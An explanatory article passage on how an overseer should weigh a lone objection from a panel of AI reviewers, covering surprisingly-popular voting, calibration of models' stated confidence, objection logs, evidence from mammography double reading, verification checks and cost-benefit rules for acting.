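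A panel of five with one dissenter is a much harder case. Suppose the payment reviewers err independently and make perfect predictions. A reviewer that approves predicts that about 5.5% of the others will object, and one that objects predicts about 16%. With four approvals and one objection, the average prediction is 7.5%, but the actual share of objections is 20%. The objection is therefore "surprisingly popular" and wins, although the chance of a fault is only 0.76%.

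On a panel of thousands, the method would work perfectly, because about 5% would object to a sound change and 60% to a faulty one. With five reviewers, the share of objections can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, so even one objection exceeds the predicted share. The method would then stop every change that anyone objects to, including 222 sound changes in every 1,000. In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026) likewise state the guarantee only for a crowd that grows without limit.

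The predictions may still be useful as a clue. Prelec told MIT that, very roughly, "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention". If a reviewer expects the other four to approve and can name what they will have missed, the overseer can check it. A reviewer that expected everyone to object has probably misjudged either the change or the panel.

### Predictions among language models

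Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to language models in *Beyond Majority Voting*. They used records of past answers, rather than asking the models for predictions, to estimate how often one model gives a certain answer when another model gives it. In a simulation with four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on two-option questions, the surprisingly popular answer was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the majority answer.

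The method can backfire. In one of their examples, two models are always right and two guess at random. If both guessers pick the wrong answer, the panel splits two to two, and the wrong answer is the surprising one because only the accurate models' agreement was predictable.

Ai and colleagues therefore reversed the calculation, using the prediction that would follow if each model had given a different answer. Their version was right 90.5% of the time in the simulation, about the same as the best single model. On three real sets of questions, with four models including GPT-4o, it beat majority voting by only 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points. Weighting the models by their accuracies, estimated from their agreement without any correct answers, did equally well or slightly better.

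That difference was larger on hard questions. When at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, majority voting was right 17.2% of the time, the reversed method 18.7% and the estimated weights 24.8%. This gives little support to a lone objector. In Ai and colleagues' setting, where neither answer to a yes-or-no question is more likely at the start, both the original and the reversed method follow the majority if all the models are equally accurate.

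Models could also make the predictions themselves if they knew more about one another. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) gives a model past questions with two other models' answers, then has it predict one model's next answer from the other's. But the paper uses these predictions to evaluate and train models, so it doesn't show whether they would help an overseer identify a correct objection.

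### Can stated confidence be taken at face value?

The discussion so far assumes that when an adviser gives an answer with 60% confidence, it has a 60% chance of being right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct.

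The error depended heavily on difficulty. In one test, the models guessed how long a person of a given age and sex would live, and stated the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, they gave an average probability of 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they gave 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. Models that reason before answering adjusted to difficulty much better. The correlation between their stated and actual probabilities averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

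Somewhat newer models vary widely in their Brier scores, where lower is better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about as well as the one human volunteer, but five models scored worse than random guessing would. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and reported confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100% on nearly all its answers. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so some of this range reflects how many questions each model answered correctly.

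Flash-Lite was poorly calibrated even though it was one of Google's most recent models in the test. Models also err in different directions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, while *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy in an audit that included a small Gemma model. Discounting every model's confidence by the same amount would therefore make some forecasts worse.

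Neither *ConfidenceBench* nor Michael and colleagues' study covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better calibrated. Their questions also differ from the overseer's. Both studies mostly measured how sure a model was of its own answer, and faults in the payment example are rare. Suppose a reviewer's forecasts would be perfectly calibrated if half of all changes were faulty. If only 2% are faulty, a 60% forecast of a fault should count as 3%, and a 90% forecast as 16%.

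A model's internal activity may indicate its accuracy better than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy in models' internal activity, almost unrelated to the activity behind their stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match this information reduced its error. This requires access to a model's internals, which a company using a commercial model over the internet usually lacks. Developers can also train models to state better probabilities, but the company can use its own records to correct the probabilities it gets.

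### Recalibrating from records

The simplest way to correct an adviser's probabilities is to group its past forecasts by stated probability and count how often the predicted event happened in each group. If a reviewer said that 100 past changes each had about a 90% chance of a fault, and 30 of them did have one, the overseer should read its next 90% as 30%. The 95% confidence interval for that 30% is 22% to 40%. If the same rate came from only 20 forecasts, six of them followed by faults, the interval would be 15% to 52%.

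When there are too few forecasts to fill the groups, fitting a single number works better. *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by a constant, *T*, chosen to give the best fit to past cases. With *T* = 2, a forecast of 90% becomes 75%, but 5% becomes 19%, because dividing the log-odds pulls everything towards 50%. For rare faults, the correction should pull towards the base rate instead:

corrected log-odds = base-rate log-odds + (stated log-odds − base-rate log-odds) / *T*.

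With a base rate of 2% and *T* = 2, 90% becomes 30%, 60% becomes 15% and 5% becomes 3.2%. If only the fifth payment reviewer is overconfident, correcting its 60% to 15% lowers the panel's mean from 16% to 7%.

The company should fit the correction on some of its cases and test it on others. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, warns that even an informative self-assessment gets worse when the questions change. A correction fitted to small bug fixes may fail on a redesign of the whole payment system. The company should also check the combined forecast, since Peng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the average of several calibrated forecasts can be miscalibrated.

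### A confident objection from an overconfident adviser

High confidence is informative only if a reviewer expresses it more often when right than when wrong. For example, three reviewers might each examine 1,000 payment changes and make 12 correct objections and 49 mistaken ones, differing only in how often they claim to be 95% sure of a fault.

| Reviewer | Objections at 95%: right / wrong | Share right | Probability of a fault if it alone objects at 95% |
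|---|---|---|---|
| Claims 95% every time | 12 / 49 | 20% | 0.76% |
| Claims 95% often | 10 / 30 | 25% | 1.0% |
| Claims 95% selectively | 10 / 5 | 67% | 5.9% |

The last column assumes that the other four payment reviewers gave bare approvals and err independently. The first reviewer's confidence adds nothing, so the overseer should treat its objection as a bare vote. The second reviewer's confidence adds very little. The third reviewer is overconfident too, since 67% is well below 95%, but its confident objection is worth almost eight times as much as the first reviewer's. When the third reviewer objects without claiming 95%, the chance of a fault is only 0.14%.

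These figures are uncertain even with 1,000 past changes. The third reviewer was right in 10 of its 15 confident objections, and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 42% to 85%. If the approving reviewers tend to make the same errors, all the figures in the last column would be higher. If their four approvals counted as only one, a confident objection from the third reviewer would mean about a 46% chance of a fault.

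## How often lone objections turn out to be right

When only one of the five payment reviewers objects, and gives no reason, the chance of a fault could be anywhere from 0.05% to 9%, depending on what we assume about how the reviewers' errors overlap. An overseer with good records can replace those assumptions with a count of how many past lone objections proved right. In published counts for AI models and for radiologists, lone objections proved right from about 1% to 47% of the time, so a company needs a figure from its own records.

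### Two models against one

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions from six public tests. Each model answered alone, then read the others' responses in two rounds of discussion. At the end, the models split two to one on 686 questions, and the model in the minority was right on 175 of them, or 25.5%. The 1 − *p* rule gives the same figure for independent advisers who are each right about three quarters of the time. Across the six tests, the minority's success rate ranged from 14% (working out what pronouns refer to) to 47% (common sense).

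Always siding with the minority would have corrected 175 answers and, by the researchers' count, spoiled 511, lowering accuracy by 19 percentage points. This is a worst case, because they counted a reversal as harmful whenever the minority was wrong. On questions with more than two options, both sides can be wrong, and then a reversal doesn't affect accuracy. The totals suggest that the 511 include some of these cases. If the majority had been right in all 511, unanimous answers would have been right only 74% of the time, no more often than the majority in a split. That would be odd but possible, since unanimous answers did no better than split ones on the pronoun test, which has only two options. When advisers can only approve or object, one side has to be right, so this overcounting can't happen.

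### Which minorities were right

He and colleagues then trained a classifier, a small program built from decision trees, to decide from 22 features of each debate when to overturn the majority. It reversed 48 decisions, 39 correctly and 9 wrongly, and raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points out of a possible gain of 10. GPT-4o, which read the full debates and picked the answer it judged best supported, made 70 correct reversals and 94 wrong ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

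The three features the classifier used most often were how many times models endorsed the minority's reasoning, how many times they endorsed the majority's, and the difference between the two counts. According to He and colleagues, the majority's lead was fragile if the minority's reasoning drew nearly as much agreement. The next most used features were the number of models that had switched sides without a substantive reason and the gap between the scores that GPT-4o gave each side's reasoning without knowing the correct answer. When the researchers removed all ten features describing how the models argued, wrong reversals rose from 9 to 15. With only those ten, the classifier still made 31 correct reversals and 9 wrong ones.

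An overseer shouldn't turn these features into rules. The ranking counts how often the classifier used a feature, which doesn't show how strongly the feature indicated that the minority was correct. And in six of the nine wrong reversals, the mistaken minority looked much like a correct one, for example because it held its position throughout or sounded confident.

| Test | Two-to-one splits | Minority right | Classifier's reversals: right / wrong |
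|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 33 | 42% | 5 / 0 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 115 | 47% | 3 / 2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76 | 21% | 11 / 0 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and engineering) | 236 | 21% | 16 / 7 |
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 76 | 28% | 3 / 0 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 150 | 14% | 1 / 0 |

Minority answers were right most often on common-sense questions, but the classifier recovered only 3 of the 54 correct ones. In mathematics it recovered 11 of 16 without a mistake, probably because a dissenting model could point to the step where the others had miscalculated.

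About 43% of GPT-4o's reversals were right, compared with the 25.5% expected from reversing splits at random. It still lost accuracy because the test counts a wrong reversal and a missed one as equally bad. But for the payment company, where a fault costs $1 million and a stop costs $40,000, a 43% chance of a fault would easily justify a stop.

The exact figures are not very reliable. The models were small or are now old, and the science test contributed only 33 splits. The researchers also chose a separate threshold for each test, using the same questions they reported results on. With a single threshold for all six tests, also chosen using those questions, the gain fell from 1.7 points to 1.1.

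The votes also came after discussion, which removes many objections. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models judge whether programs were correct, and followed 291 programs through three rounds of debate. One round raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of those. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, and no judge dissented on any of them. The 25.5% therefore covers only dissents that remained after discussion, and an overseer who collects votes separately can't assume it applies. On a slightly smaller set of programs, asking the judges to look again without showing them any other verdicts produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity, so a log of objections should use each adviser's first verdict.

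### Larger panels and close votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports the separate votes of nine judges on whether the second statement in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Exactly one judge disagreed with the other eight on 178 of 1,000 pairs. The majority was wrong on 21% of these, compared with 9% of the pairs on which all nine agreed. If the judges had erred independently, an eight-to-one majority would have been wrong about 0.1% of the time. Because there were three possible answers, the dissenter may also have been wrong when the majority was, so at most 21% of these lone dissenters were right.

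When the majority of a large panel is wrong, someone on the panel usually has the right answer, as Manrique and colleagues found with questions on Colombian law. This doesn't make a typical dissenter credible, because dissenters also appear on the many questions that the majority gets right.

A close vote is a different warning from a lone objection. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, August 2026) reports how seven AI judges from seven companies voted on 3,241 programs, about 80% of which were correct. A four-to-three vote is "pivotal" because changing one vote can change the result.

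| | Four-to-three votes | All other votes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs that the majority rejected | 33.7% | 7.5% |
| Faulty programs that the majority accepted | 53.6% | 39.1% |
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong | 38% | 14% |

These rates imply that when four of the seven judges objected, the program was faulty about 27% of the time. When three objected, it was faulty about 18% of the time, close to the base rate of 20%. Several judges objected far too readily. One rejected 53% of all programs and judged 58.5% of them correctly, while the most accurate judge rejected 10.5% and judged 87.2% correctly. An objection from a judge that rejects about half of all programs carries little information, whether or not other judges also object.

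The close votes had the highest error rate, but 370 of the panel's 569 wrong verdicts had a majority of at least five to two. An overseer who investigates only close votes would miss all 370, including any that only one judge had objected to.

### Two readers of a mammogram

The largest records of lone objections come from breast cancer screening. In Norway's screening programme, two radiologists independently score each mammogram from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious). If either gives a 2 or higher, they discuss whether to recall the woman for further tests, and consult a third radiologist if they can't agree. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, analysed the records of 487,118 women in this programme.

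In 35,818 cases, only one of the two radiologists flagged the mammogram, and tests found cancer in 697 of those women, or 1.9%. That is about three times the 0.62% rate among all women screened. When both radiologists flagged the mammogram, the rate was 16%. A lone flag was therefore almost always a false alarm, but a programme that ignored lone flags would have missed those 697 cancers, which were 23% of all the cancers the screening found.

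AI reviewers also find many errors that other AI reviewers miss. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs, then compared a second review by the same model in a fresh session with a review by a different strong model. Of the errors that at least one of them found, both found 41%, so discarding errors that only one reported would have lost the other 59%.

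How often a lone objection is right depends on the setting. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) covers two years of cases in which readers disagreed at one screening unit in Northern Ireland, and reports 40 cancers among 815 women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes adding software to the usual two radiologists in Germany. The software flagged 861 women whom neither radiologist had flagged, and 10 of them had cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes another German system, which shows an alert when a radiologist reads a mammogram as normal but the software finds it suspicious.

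| Who raised the flag alone | Flags | Cancers found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, against two radiologists (Germany) | 861 | 10 | 1.2% |
| One of two radiologists (Norway) | 35,818 | 697 | 1.9% |
| One of two radiologists (Northern Ireland) | 815 | 40 | 4.9% |
| Software, against a radiologist's normal reading (Germany) | 2,233 | 204 | 9.1% |

Part of the difference between the two German systems comes from how readily they flag mammograms. The one with the 1.2% yield flagged 8% of all mammograms, while the alert system's stricter threshold flagged only 1.5%. The alert also contradicted only one radiologist when it appeared, instead of two.

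### Choosing the reference class

A *reference class* is the set of past cases that an overseer uses to estimate a rate for the present one. The payment company could use every lone objection it has recorded, only those about payment software, or only those that one reviewer has raised about refunds. A narrower class resembles the present case more closely, but it contains fewer objections, so the estimated rate is less certain.

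Going by the counts above, the company should group objections by subject, by the size of the majority, and by how readily the objector objects, as long as each group has enough objections to be useful. It should always separate votes cast before a discussion from those cast after it. A new version of a model may behave differently, so its objections should be counted separately from those of the old version.

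The overseer should choose the reference class before reading the objection, because anyone who chooses afterwards can usually find a class in which an unwelcome objection looks weak.

### The objection log

The company can only count objections that it has written down. The record made before any discussion already holds each adviser's verdict, reason and confidence. For each lone objection, the log should add:

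- the version of every model on the panel, and the prompt
- the objection's subject
- whether anyone checked it and why they chose it, for instance because it sounded alarming or because it came up in a random draw
- the outcome, with the date and the evidence

The company also has to decide in advance what counts as "right", as organisations do when they publish how many staff reports they substantiated. Suppose a reviewer warns that a change will cause double charges, and the engineers find that it loses some payments instead. The reviewer was right to object to the change but wrong about the reason. The log should record these two results separately, because the overseer will use the first rate to decide whether to investigate an objection and the second to decide whether to believe its explanation.

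The log shouldn't list an unchecked objection as a false alarm, because nobody knows whether it was right. When the company drops a change because of an objection, somebody has to examine the abandoned code to find out, since a fault in unused code causes no trouble. If a reviewer repeats one objection to five drafts of the same change, the log should count it once, because five entries would make a single success or failure look like a pattern.

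### Estimating a rate from few cases

A new log contains too few objections for a reliable percentage. If two of the first three prove right, the raw rate is 67%, which nobody should believe. The usual remedy is to start from a *prior*, an estimate made before seeing the data. For a rate, a convenient prior is the beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), which works like an earlier record of *a* correct objections and *b* mistaken ones. If *r* of *n* new objections prove right, the updated estimate is

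(*a* + *r*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

A Beta(1, 9) prior is equivalent to starting with ten imaginary objections, one of them right. After 2 correct objections out of 3, the estimated rate at which lone objections are right is 3/13, or 23%. After 6 out of 40, it is 7/50, or 14%, with a 95% probability that the true rate lies between about 6% and 25%. After 60 out of 400, it is 14.9%, and the prior has little effect.

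A prior of 10% is well below the 25.5% in *Minority Sentinel* but slightly above the highest figure calculated for a bare objection from the payment reviewers. Where faults are that rare, the company might prefer Beta(1, 24), which starts the estimate at 4%. Six correct objections out of 40 would then give an estimate of 10.8% instead of 14%. If two reasonable priors lead to different decisions, the log is still too short to settle which decision is right.

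The rate at which a broad class of objections turns out to be right can serve as the prior for a narrower class. Suppose 14% of all lone objections are right, but one reviewer has raised six about refunds and four were right. Giving the general rate the weight of ten objections makes the prior Beta(1.4, 8.6). The estimate for that reviewer's lone objections about refunds is then 5.4/16, or 34%, compared with 67% from the six alone.

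### Checking only the alarming objections

Busy overseers investigate the objections that worry them most and dismiss the rest. They can then use the log to work out how often alarming objections are right, but that rate can be very different from the rate for all lone objections.

AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, an article on a radiology news site, describes a trial with 54,991 women. Radiologists recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. They recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the software had flagged, and 22% of those recalled had cancer. For every 1,000 lone flags, follow-up tests therefore found about ten cancers for the software and five for a radiologist, a ratio of about two to one. Among recalled women, the cancer rate was more than six times as high for the software's lone flags, but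 most of that difference came from the radiologists' choice of which flags to follow up.

Dismissed objections can also be correct. In Norway, the radiologists recalled 8,810 of the 35,818 women with a lone flag, and 7.9% of those they recalled had cancer. The 1.9% rate for all lone flags is right only if none of the other 27,008 women had cancer. Martiniussen and colleagues followed up those women and found that doctors had diagnosed cancer in 340 of them (about 1.3%) by the end of the next screening round, two years later, compared with 0.5% of the women whom both radiologists had cleared. Some of these cancers must have developed after the flag, so the true share of correct lone flags was between 1.9% and 2.9%.

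A company can correct for this by also checking a random sample of the objections it would otherwise dismiss. Suppose it has logged 200 lone objections. Engineers investigated the 40 most alarming, and six were right. They then draw 40 of the other 160 at random, investigate them just as thoroughly, and find that one was right. Each objection in the sample stands for four, so the 160 probably contain about four correct ones. The overall rate is

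(6 + 4) / 200 = 5%.

Applying the 15% rate from the alarming objections to all 200 would have tripled that figure, and counting every unchecked objection as wrong would have given 3%. The estimate is still rough. Finding one correct objection in a sample of 40 milder ones is compatible with a true rate of about 0.1% to 13% for that group, which puts the overall rate between 3% and 14%. A company can narrow this range by continuing to sample a few dismissed objections each month.

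Once the log separates alarming objections from mild ones, the overseer should use the rate for the new objection's group. With the Beta(1, 9) prior, that rate is 14% for alarming objections and 4% for mild ones.

### Counting the majority's approval only once

A rate measured on lone objections already reflects the majority's approval, because the other members approved in every case in the log. Suppose the company has found that 14% of lone objections on its five-member panel are right. If one member objects to a new change and the other four approve it, the estimate that the objection is right should stay at 14%. Multiplying the odds by 0.42 for each approval, as in the formula for independent advisers, would count the four approvals twice and lower the estimate to 0.5%.

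A rate drawn from a reviewer's whole record, such as the 20% precision of a payment reviewer working alone, must be discounted because it includes faults that every other reviewer would also have caught. The log should therefore show whether a rate covers all of a reviewer's objections or only the lone ones.

The rate at which lone objections turn out to be right also applies only to the panel it was measured on. If the company adds two reviewers and both approve, their approvals are new evidence that the old rate doesn't reflect. These approvals should lower the estimate more if the new reviewers can catch many of the faults that the first four miss.

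## Checking an objection and deciding whether to act

An estimate such as 0.76%, whether from a formula or a log of past cases, describes a typical lone objection. The overseer has to check this particular objection to learn whether it is right. Checks can cost anywhere from a few cents to thousands of dollars, so it makes sense to start with the cheapest and stop when the next one costs more than it is worth.

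### Five checks

1. State the exact claim in dispute.
2. Ask what evidence the other advisers lacked.
3. Test any factual or computational claim directly.
4. Put the question to fresh copies of the models and to a different model, without showing them the votes.
5. Consult a human expert.

With one more query, the overseer can ask the objector for a claim that an engineer can test, such as "the code charges a card twice if the bank's reply takes more than 30 seconds" instead of "this change may be unsafe". The overseer should also confirm that the code the objector cites exists. The validation rules in *PROBE* (2026), a study of bugs that coding agents find, reject a finding if the quoted code isn't in the file, but treat a wrong line number as a detail to correct.

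The record of what each adviser read shows whether the objector had information the approvers lacked. If only the objector read the log of past outages, the probability of a fault rises from 0.76% to about 20% when the four approvals are set aside, the figure for one reviewer working alone. If the other four still approve after reading the log, and their errors are independent, the estimate returns to 0.76%.

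Extra reviewers can't make up for a missing document. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small tests in which AI reviewers checked short Python functions, each with one planted bug. One function used the wrong method of interpolation, but nothing in the code showed which method the business required. In all five runs, the reviewer complained about something else and said the implementation was correct.

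### Testing the claim directly

An engineer can test the claim about double charges by delaying the bank's reply in a test system and counting the charges. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) followed 53 reports of bugs that AI had found, each sent with a small program that reproduced the failure. Software maintainers reached a definite verdict on 39 and accepted 37 of them, or 95%. People had also checked these reports before sending them, so the reproductions alone don't explain the high acceptance rate.

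A reproduction can mislead if the test uses the code in a way that the real system never does. The rules in *PROBE* therefore require a separate check of whether the fault is reachable and the behaviour is wrong. A failed reproduction is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the engineer may have missed the right conditions. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) cautions that such a failure doesn't show that the report is wrong.

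An objection can also be true without being a reason to stop. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examined 27 cases in which Claude 5.5 models rejected a patch that counted as correct. In 24, the model named a real defect. The official fix had the same defect in 18 of those, and in five the defect was outside what the patch was supposed to fix. Only one objection described a defect that doesn't occur. If the payment software already charges some cards twice, the company should fix that, but holding back an unrelated change won't help.

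Direct tests also work for reports and spreadsheets. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each office task ten times and compared the results. On one set of tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, the most common value was correct for only 47% of the disputed claims, although at least one attempt had the correct value for 74% of them. Their system looks for the check that best distinguishes between the competing values. In a worked example, two attempts give a company's revenue as 100 million and a third gives 120 million. The file history shows that the first two used a draft and the third used the final report.

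Across five sets of tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 49.6 with a single attempt, 50.4 with majority voting and 50.6 when the model judged the attempts by reading them. Choosing an attempt by checking claims against the files raised the score to 53.7, and correcting the chosen attempt raised it to 56.1.

Zhang and colleagues also had the system test claims on which all ten attempts agreed, since 34% of those claims were wrong. In about 70% of the shared errors it failed to correct, the system had checked a correct intermediate result, but the mistake came in a later step. An overseer should therefore ask what a test covered before trusting a claim because the test found no error.

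### Asking a fresh model and a human expert

A fresh model should get a neutral question, such as "What happens if the bank's reply arrives late?", with no hint of who voted for what. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Beyond Answer Voting*. A small model answered each question three times, and a larger model then examined a specific claim on which the answers conflicted. The larger model didn't see the vote, and it worked out the disputed fact for itself before comparing the two claims.

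Over 4,868 questions, the procedure corrected 63 wrong answers and made 29 right ones wrong when the small model was Qwen2.5-7B. With Llama3.1-8B, it corrected 38 and made seven wrong. In one harmful case, the larger model missed a contradiction and the system overturned a correct two-to-one majority. A fresh model's verdict is therefore one more piece of evidence, with its own catch rate and false-objection rate. A fresh copy of the objector will probably repeat the objection, so it adds less than a different model does.

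Experts, too, should form a view before they see the votes. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a clinical expert judged 100 claims that an AI system had accepted, without seeing any model's verdict, to avoid being swayed. Kota's results suggest that a person should check cases where the models split. When the three models in Kota's study agreed, they were right 88% of the time, but when they split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. High average confidence didn't help identify the splits that the majority got right.

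The table shows how each result changes the estimate, which starts at 0.76% in every row. The rates are assumptions for illustration, and a company should replace them with its own.

| Check | Assumed rates | If the result supports the objection | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the exact claim | 80% of correct objectors and 50% of mistaken ones can name one | 1.2% | 0.31% |
| Direct test | Finds 80% of faults and raises no false alarms | 100% | 0.15% |
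| A different model | Catches 60% of faults, objects to 5% of sound changes | 8.5% | 0.32% |
| Human expert | Catches 90% of faults, objects to 2% of sound changes | 26% | 0.08% |

To combine several checks, the overseer multiplies the odds by a factor for each one, as with the reviewers' votes. This is accurate only if the checks miss different faults, so running the same test twice adds almost no evidence.

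### AgentAuditor

When advisers give long chains of reasoning, the claim in dispute can be hard to find. *AgentAuditor*, a method from February 2026, looks for the point where the chains part. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, describe the procedure:

1. Split each adviser's reasoning into single steps, such as one calculation or one factual claim.
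2. Merge steps that mean nearly the same thing, so that the chains form a tree. Advisers who reason alike share a branch, and a new branch starts where one of them departs from the rest.
3. At each fork, give an auditing model the steps that led there and the next few steps on each branch.
4. Have the auditor choose a branch by checking its facts, arithmetic, logic and assumptions, and whether it respects the terms of the question.
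5. Repeat at the next fork until one answer remains.

In the payment example, all five reviewers might agree that the software resends a request when the bank doesn't reply. The objector assumes that the bank treats the second request as a new charge, while the approvers assume that the bank recognises the duplicate. An engineer can settle this disagreement by reading the bank's documentation, without weighing the rest of their reviews.

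The researchers compared AgentAuditor with a standard language-model judge, which picks among the complete answers, and with a model that solves the problem from scratch. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers on two sets of mathematics problems. "Majority wrong" covers only problems that a minority had solved correctly.

| Method | School problems, majority right | School problems, majority wrong | Competition problems, majority right | Competition problems, majority wrong |
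|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Plain judge | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| Solving again | 76.9% | 34.7% | 75.0% | 3.6% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

Whether a method beats the majority vote depends on how often the majority is wrong. On the school problems, AgentAuditor gets the answer wrong in 2.7% of the cases where the majority is right, and gets it right in 65.4% of those where the majority is wrong, so it beats the vote if the majority is wrong in more than about 4% of these cases. The plain judge beats the vote only if the majority is wrong in more than 61% of them. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4o lowered accuracy when it read whole debates and picked a winner. AgentAuditor also used about 45% less text than the plain judge, because it reads only the passages around each fork.

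Some of this success came from training the auditor on forks where one branch led to the right answer, with the examples balanced so that counting supporters wouldn't help. The auditor still sees how many advisers support each branch, so an overseer who uses an untrained model should remove those counts. The tests used three agents built on small open models, and the benefit shrank as the models improved. On the school problems, the average gain over majority voting was 3 to 4 percentage points with the weakest model but less than one point with the strongest. The method also can't help when every adviser makes the same mistake.

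### Persuasive reasoning and persistence

A well-argued objection still needs these checks, because wrong arguments can also persuade. Hao and colleagues found 487 cases in which GPT-4o kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and when it saw only the other copies' answers, but switched after reading their reasoning. The switch corrected a wrong answer in 146 cases, replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 166, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 175. When Kota's models debated, they made 43 helpful changes and 45 harmful ones.

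Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems changed people's political attitudes more than elite debaters did. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and writing speeds, which suggests it came from the quantity of information. A long, detailed objection may therefore impress an overseer more than it should.

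Hearing both sides helps people judge a claim. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge claims about unfamiliar technologies. Those who questioned a single AI arguing for one answer were right 51% of the time beforehand and 49% afterward. Those who read a debate between two AIs improved from 41% to 58%. An overseer who can't test an objector's claim should at least ask one of the approvers to respond to it, though 58% accuracy is still far from reliable.

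An objector's persistence is also weak evidence, but for a different reason. In Qian (2026), *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, models debated opinion questions and kept their initial option in 92% to 97% of comparisons. Suppose correct objectors hold their position 97% of the time and mistaken ones 92% of the time. Persistence would then raise the estimated probability that the objector is right from 0.76% to only 0.80%. Models gave way far more often in some of the conformity experiments, so the company would have to measure how its own advisers behave. Confidence after a debate is weak evidence too. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports that it correlated at 0.69 with the models' earlier confidence but at only 0.10 with whether they were right.

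### The rule for acting

Let *p* be the probability of a fault, *L* the loss if the faulty change goes live, *c* the cost of a check and *d* the probability that the check finds a fault if there is one. Releasing the change without a check has an expected loss of *pL*. With a check, the company pays *c* and suffers the loss only if there is a fault that the check misses, so the expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. The check is worth making when this is less than *pL*, which simplifies to

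*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

For the lone objection, *p* is 0.76% and *L* is $1 million. A check that finds 80% of faults is worth 0.0076 × $1,000,000 × 0.8, or about $6,100. It costs $500, so the company should make it. Cancelling the release would cost $50,000 to avoid an expected loss of about $7,600, so the objection doesn't justify that. If the check finds nothing, the probability of a fault falls to

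*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*) = 0.0076 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.0076 × 0.8), or about 0.15%.

The company can then release the change, or run another check if that check would find different faults. A second independent check of the same quality would be worth about $1,200 and a third only about $250. Each check costs $500, so the company should stop after two.

About 200 of every 1,000 changes draw a lone objection. Checking each once would cost about $100,000 and find 1.2 faults on average, which would otherwise cost $1.2 million. The formula leaves out the cost of acting on what the check finds. If the company cancels the release when the check finds a fault, the check is worth $5,800 instead of $6,100. False alarms matter more, because if the check flagged 2% of sound changes as faulty and the company cancelled those too, that would add about $1,000 to the cost of each check.

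Checking remains worthwhile for most plausible estimates of the probability of a fault, but the decision not to cancel is less secure. Depending on how the reviewers' errors overlap, that probability could be anywhere from 0.05% to 9.3%. At 0.05%, the check is worth $400, slightly less than it costs. At 9.3%, cancelling is cheaper than releasing the change unchecked, but checking first is cheaper still. The company would then cancel only if the check found a fault, at an expected cost of about $23,000 instead of the $50,000 cost of cancelling outright. In this case the check is valuable because it can prevent a needless cancellation, a benefit the simple formula leaves out. In general, a check is worth the amount by which it is expected to reduce the cost of the best decision.

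### Graded responses

An overseer can check an objection before deciding whether to ignore it or stop the release. The thresholds below follow from the same costs, plus an assumed $2,000 for each day of delay.

| Response | When it makes sense | Probability of a fault in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Note the objection and release the change | No check is worth its cost | Below 0.06% |
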